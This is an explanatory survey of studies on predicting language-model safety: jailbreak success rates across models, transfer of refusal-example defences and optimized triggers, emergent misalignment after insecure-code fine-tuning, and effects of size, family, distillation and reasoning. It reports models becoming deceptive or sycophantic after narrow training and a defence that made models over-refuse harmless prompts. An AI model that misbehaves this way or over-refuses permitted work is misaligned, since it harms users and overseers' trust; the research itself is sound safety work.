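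Such a search can fail by flagging safe models or by missing unsafe ones. Precision is the share of flagged models that belong to the highest quarter, and recall is the share of that quarter that the search flags. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.25 because a quarter of the models qualify.

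With 50 prompts, about 98% fewer than the full set, the blend scored 0.94. This is a good result for a short test, but it is weaker evidence that measurements transfer between models, because direct measurement alone did almost as well and the map alone scored 0.87. The map was more useful with very few prompts. With five, it scored 0.67 alone, compared with 0.59 for direct measurement.

A simpler prediction is the average attack success rate of the provider's other models. The blend had a smaller average error than this prediction once it had five prompts. The comparison slightly favours the blend, because some providers had no other known model, and for those the simpler prediction was the average of all known models.

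Helm and colleagues also tried the Rasch model, a method from educational testing that accounts for how hard each prompt is. With ten or more prompts, it did better than the map alone. Combining the Rasch model with the map and the direct measurement worked best. With five prompts, this combination had an average error of 10.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone.

These error figures rely on a crude rule that counts any answer of at least ten characters as a successful attack unless it contains one of 30 stock refusal phrases. A judge model gave lower attack success rates but ranked the models similarly (a correlation of 0.87), so the rankings are more trustworthy than the percentages.

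When the work was repeated with a single model, Gemma 3 4B, under 100 different system prompts, its attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% with the same weights. A company that adds its own system prompt therefore cannot assume that a model's published score still applies.

### Passing a defence to a similar model

The map can also help to choose a defence, which in this study is an example of a harmful request and a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. For each of 23 models, Helm and colleagues tried 220 such examples and kept the one that lowered the attack success rate most. They then used the examples they kept to protect other models.

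Thirty models allowed a comparison between an example tuned on the nearest model and one tuned on a model from the same provider. The nearest model's example lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, and the same-provider example lowered it by 28.6, a difference of 4.1 points. With the judge model, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points, a difference of 0.9 points. The nearest model's example did better on 14 of the 30 models and worse on eight.

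Matching examples to models may not be necessary. On the 15 models that received every tuned example, using the best single example for all of them lowered the attack success rate by 28.2 points, while choosing an example for each model by nearness lowered it by 27.6. However, a developer would not know in advance which example was best.

The defence also caused over-refusal. When the 23 models used their own tuned examples, the share of harmless prompts they answered fell from 73% to 41%. In a check on new attacks, compliance with harmful requests fell by about as much as compliance with harmless ones. The effect that transferred between models seems to have been mostly a general tendency to refuse.

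This is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, because the defence changes the prompt, not the weights. A map like this might help a developer guess which safety recipe to try on a new model, but Helm and colleagues did not train any models to test this.

### Whether similar models share weaknesses

Helm and colleagues compared overall rates. Two studies from 2025 reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether the particular prompts that get past one model's safeguards also get past another's.

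In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,329 existing jailbreak prompts. They measured similarity between models on 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others that a model represents most similarly in its internal activity, then compared the lists from two models. If the two lists share 60 instructions, they contain 140 different instructions in total, so the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. Overlaps above 0.5 were rare.

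When two models were highly similar, the prompts that worked best on one were always good predictors of what would work on the other. Among less similar pairs, how well they predicted this varied. The relationship between similarity and prediction was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter Llamas.

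Angell and colleagues also trained three models on answers that another developer's model had given to harmless instructions. Student and teacher became more similar and shared more weaknesses. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. A developer who uses distillation to improve a model's general ability may therefore bring its weaknesses closer to the teacher's, even without harmful data.

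In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) studied triggers, which are pieces of text optimized against a particular model. Earlier research had suggested that triggers work widely on other models, but Meade and colleagues found poor and inconsistent transfer across 13 open models. Triggers optimized against either Llama 2 7B Chat or Llama 2 13B Chat did not reliably work on the other. They reproduced part of the earlier result on the models it had covered, so they attribute the different conclusion to their wider choice of models.

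### How attack type and training may explain the difference

The existing prompts in Angell and colleagues' test mostly rely on traits that many models share, such as a tendency to follow instructions. They are therefore more likely to work on a second model, even one from another developer, than optimized triggers, which can depend on details of the model they were made for.

The two studies also measured different things. Angell and colleagues tested whether the ranking of prompts on one model predicts which prompts succeed on another. If only five of 100 prompts work on the second model, but they are the five that worked best on the first, the prediction is perfect even though 95% of the prompts failed. Meade and colleagues measured how much a trigger raised the attack success rate, so they would have called this weak transfer. They also took one answer per prompt, while Angell and colleagues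 took ten and counted only the most harmful one.

Training may matter as well. Six of the 13 models had gone through preference tuning for safety, and triggers made on other models had almost no effect on them. Models with only supervised fine-tuning were much easier to jailbreak. One of these, a Llama 2 7B that Meade and colleagues had trained on the safety data from "Safety-Tuned LLaMAs", refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-tuned models but lacked their resistance to triggers. A student model trained on Llama 2 7B Chat's answers also learned to refuse such requests without gaining its teacher's resistance to triggers.

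It is less certain that preference tuning itself made the difference. The preference-tuned models came from different developers, and experts had spent a long time attacking some of them to find and fix weaknesses. In the one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data with SFT and with DPO, and both versions were about equally vulnerable to attack. They suspect the model was too small or the data insufficient. In Tülu 3, DPO lowered resistance to jailbreaks, so the method alone does not predict robustness.

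*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained on the same data can still differ in which jailbreaks they resist. This limits what any comparison of training methods can predict.

### Emergent misalignment in twelve open models

Predictions of how further training will affect a model's safety can also fail. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This spread from narrow training to broad bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

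Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then looked for it in 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, so that they could subtract any damage that fine-tuning on code does anyway. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the insecure copy scored, for two random seeds:

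| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3 30B Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The effect was consistent in two of the 12 models. Three more showed it with one seed, and the remaining seven showed no significant harm. A laboratory would have expected the effect in far more models if it had tested only GPT-4o, and would have missed it in the large models if it had tested only small ones.

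Larger models were affected more, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the drop in score. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that this depends on a few models above 200 billion parameters, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Most of these models also come from different families, so something other than size could explain the correlation.

The training data mattered at least as much. All 12 models became misaligned on the same test when the researchers trained them on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code. This may be partly because the test's questions are about harm and safety, which are much closer to medical advice than to code. The length of training mattered too. In five of the seven affected runs on code, a copy of the model saved earlier in training had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming significantly misaligned. Two groups using the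 same model and data could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one trained for longer.

Some disagreement between studies comes from the tests. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original study found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions chosen for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) applied the same procedure to eight open models and 13 training datasets, and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, so a developer who correctly predicted the overall rate would still not know which problem to expect.

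### Size as a predictor

Two large surveys from 2026 found that a model's size is a poor predictor of how well it resists attacks. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters on five sets of harmful requests and found no general relationship between size and safety. Larger Gemma models were safer than smaller ones, but larger GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama models tended to be less safe than smaller models in the same family.

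Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests on 121 open and closed models and found an advantage to size, mainly among very small models. In the Qwen3.5 family, the overall score rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, and only about three more points by 27 billion.

These results are compatible. The overall *aiXamine* score includes factual accuracy and the security of generated code, which depend on general ability as well as safety training. Li and colleagues measured only attack success, and their smallest model was already close to the size at which the gains levelled off.

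### Family and post-training

A model's family predicts its safety better than its size does, at least within one generation of models. On the jailbreak tests in *aiXamine*, where a higher score is better, Qwen3.5 models with 9, 27 and 122 billion parameters scored 98.8, 99.5 and 99.2, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 47.8. Li and colleagues also found that safety differed widely between families and that GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3 were the safest.

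Safety can change considerably between generations of a developer's models, however. Claude 3.5 scored 70.5 on the jailbreak tests and Claude 4.5 scored 98.5, while Grok's score rose from 47.4 for version 3 to 73.2 for version 4. Li and colleagues report that a Mistral model from December 2025 had an attack success rate 40.2% lower than one from 2023. Such changes may be one reason why a provider's average was a weak predictor in Helm and colleagues' study.

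Models with the same parent can also differ, because post-training can undo what they inherited. When DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning into a 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant, the success rate of attacks on the model rose from 7.9% to 58.6% on one test. Deniz and colleagues compared two ways of distilling reasoning into the same parent models. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the method used for the Cogito models improved robustness to misleading changes in wording, while R1 distillation sharply reduced it.

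The most dramatic result in *aiXamine* is a fall in this kind of robustness from 56.9 to 2.6 after R1 distillation, but it should be read with caution. The tests ask models to classify ordinary sentences reworded to mislead them, so they do not measure compliance with harmful requests. The researchers also limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so some failures could come from reasoning models running out of space. However, they found that R1 distillation had changed the models' internal activity far more than the Cogito method had, which suggests that the damage is at least partly real.

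### Reasoning ability

The three safest models in Li and colleagues' ranking all reason before they answer, but turning reasoning on does not always make a model safer. Models with an optional thinking mode allow a comparison with the same weights. The table shows the percentage of unsafe results on SORRY-Bench, including disguised requests:

| Model | Answer without thinking | Answer with thinking | Answer or reasoning trace with thinking |
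|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8.8 | 11.5 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.0 | 13.3 | 21.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Average | 9.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 |

Thinking made all three Qwen models less safe and GLM-4.5-Air safer. On average, it increased the rate of unsafe results, mostly because Li and colleagues counted a result as unsafe if either the trace or the answer contained harmful content. The increase is only 1.5 percentage points if users cannot see the trace, but users of open-weight models usually can.

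Against the strongest attacks in the study, thinking made models safer on average, apparently because they sometimes identified the problem partway through their reasoning and changed course. In Scale AI's tests, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was also much safer with thinking on. How a developer trained a model to reason about harmful requests therefore predicts its safety better than whether the model can reason.

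### Predicting one safety score from another

One safety result can be a poor guide to another, even for the same model. Deniz and colleagues found that a model's scores on its best and worst categories within the same jailbreak test differed by 47 points on average. For tests of ordinary harmful requests and similar content, the gap was 16.8 points. Models that resisted jailbreaks better also tended to refuse more harmless requests, but the correlation of 0.39 was too weak to predict over-refusal for a particular model. Scores for protecting private information were almost unrelated to most other scores. For example, Qwen3.5 27B had the highest jailbreak score in the published top 20 and the lowest privacy score.
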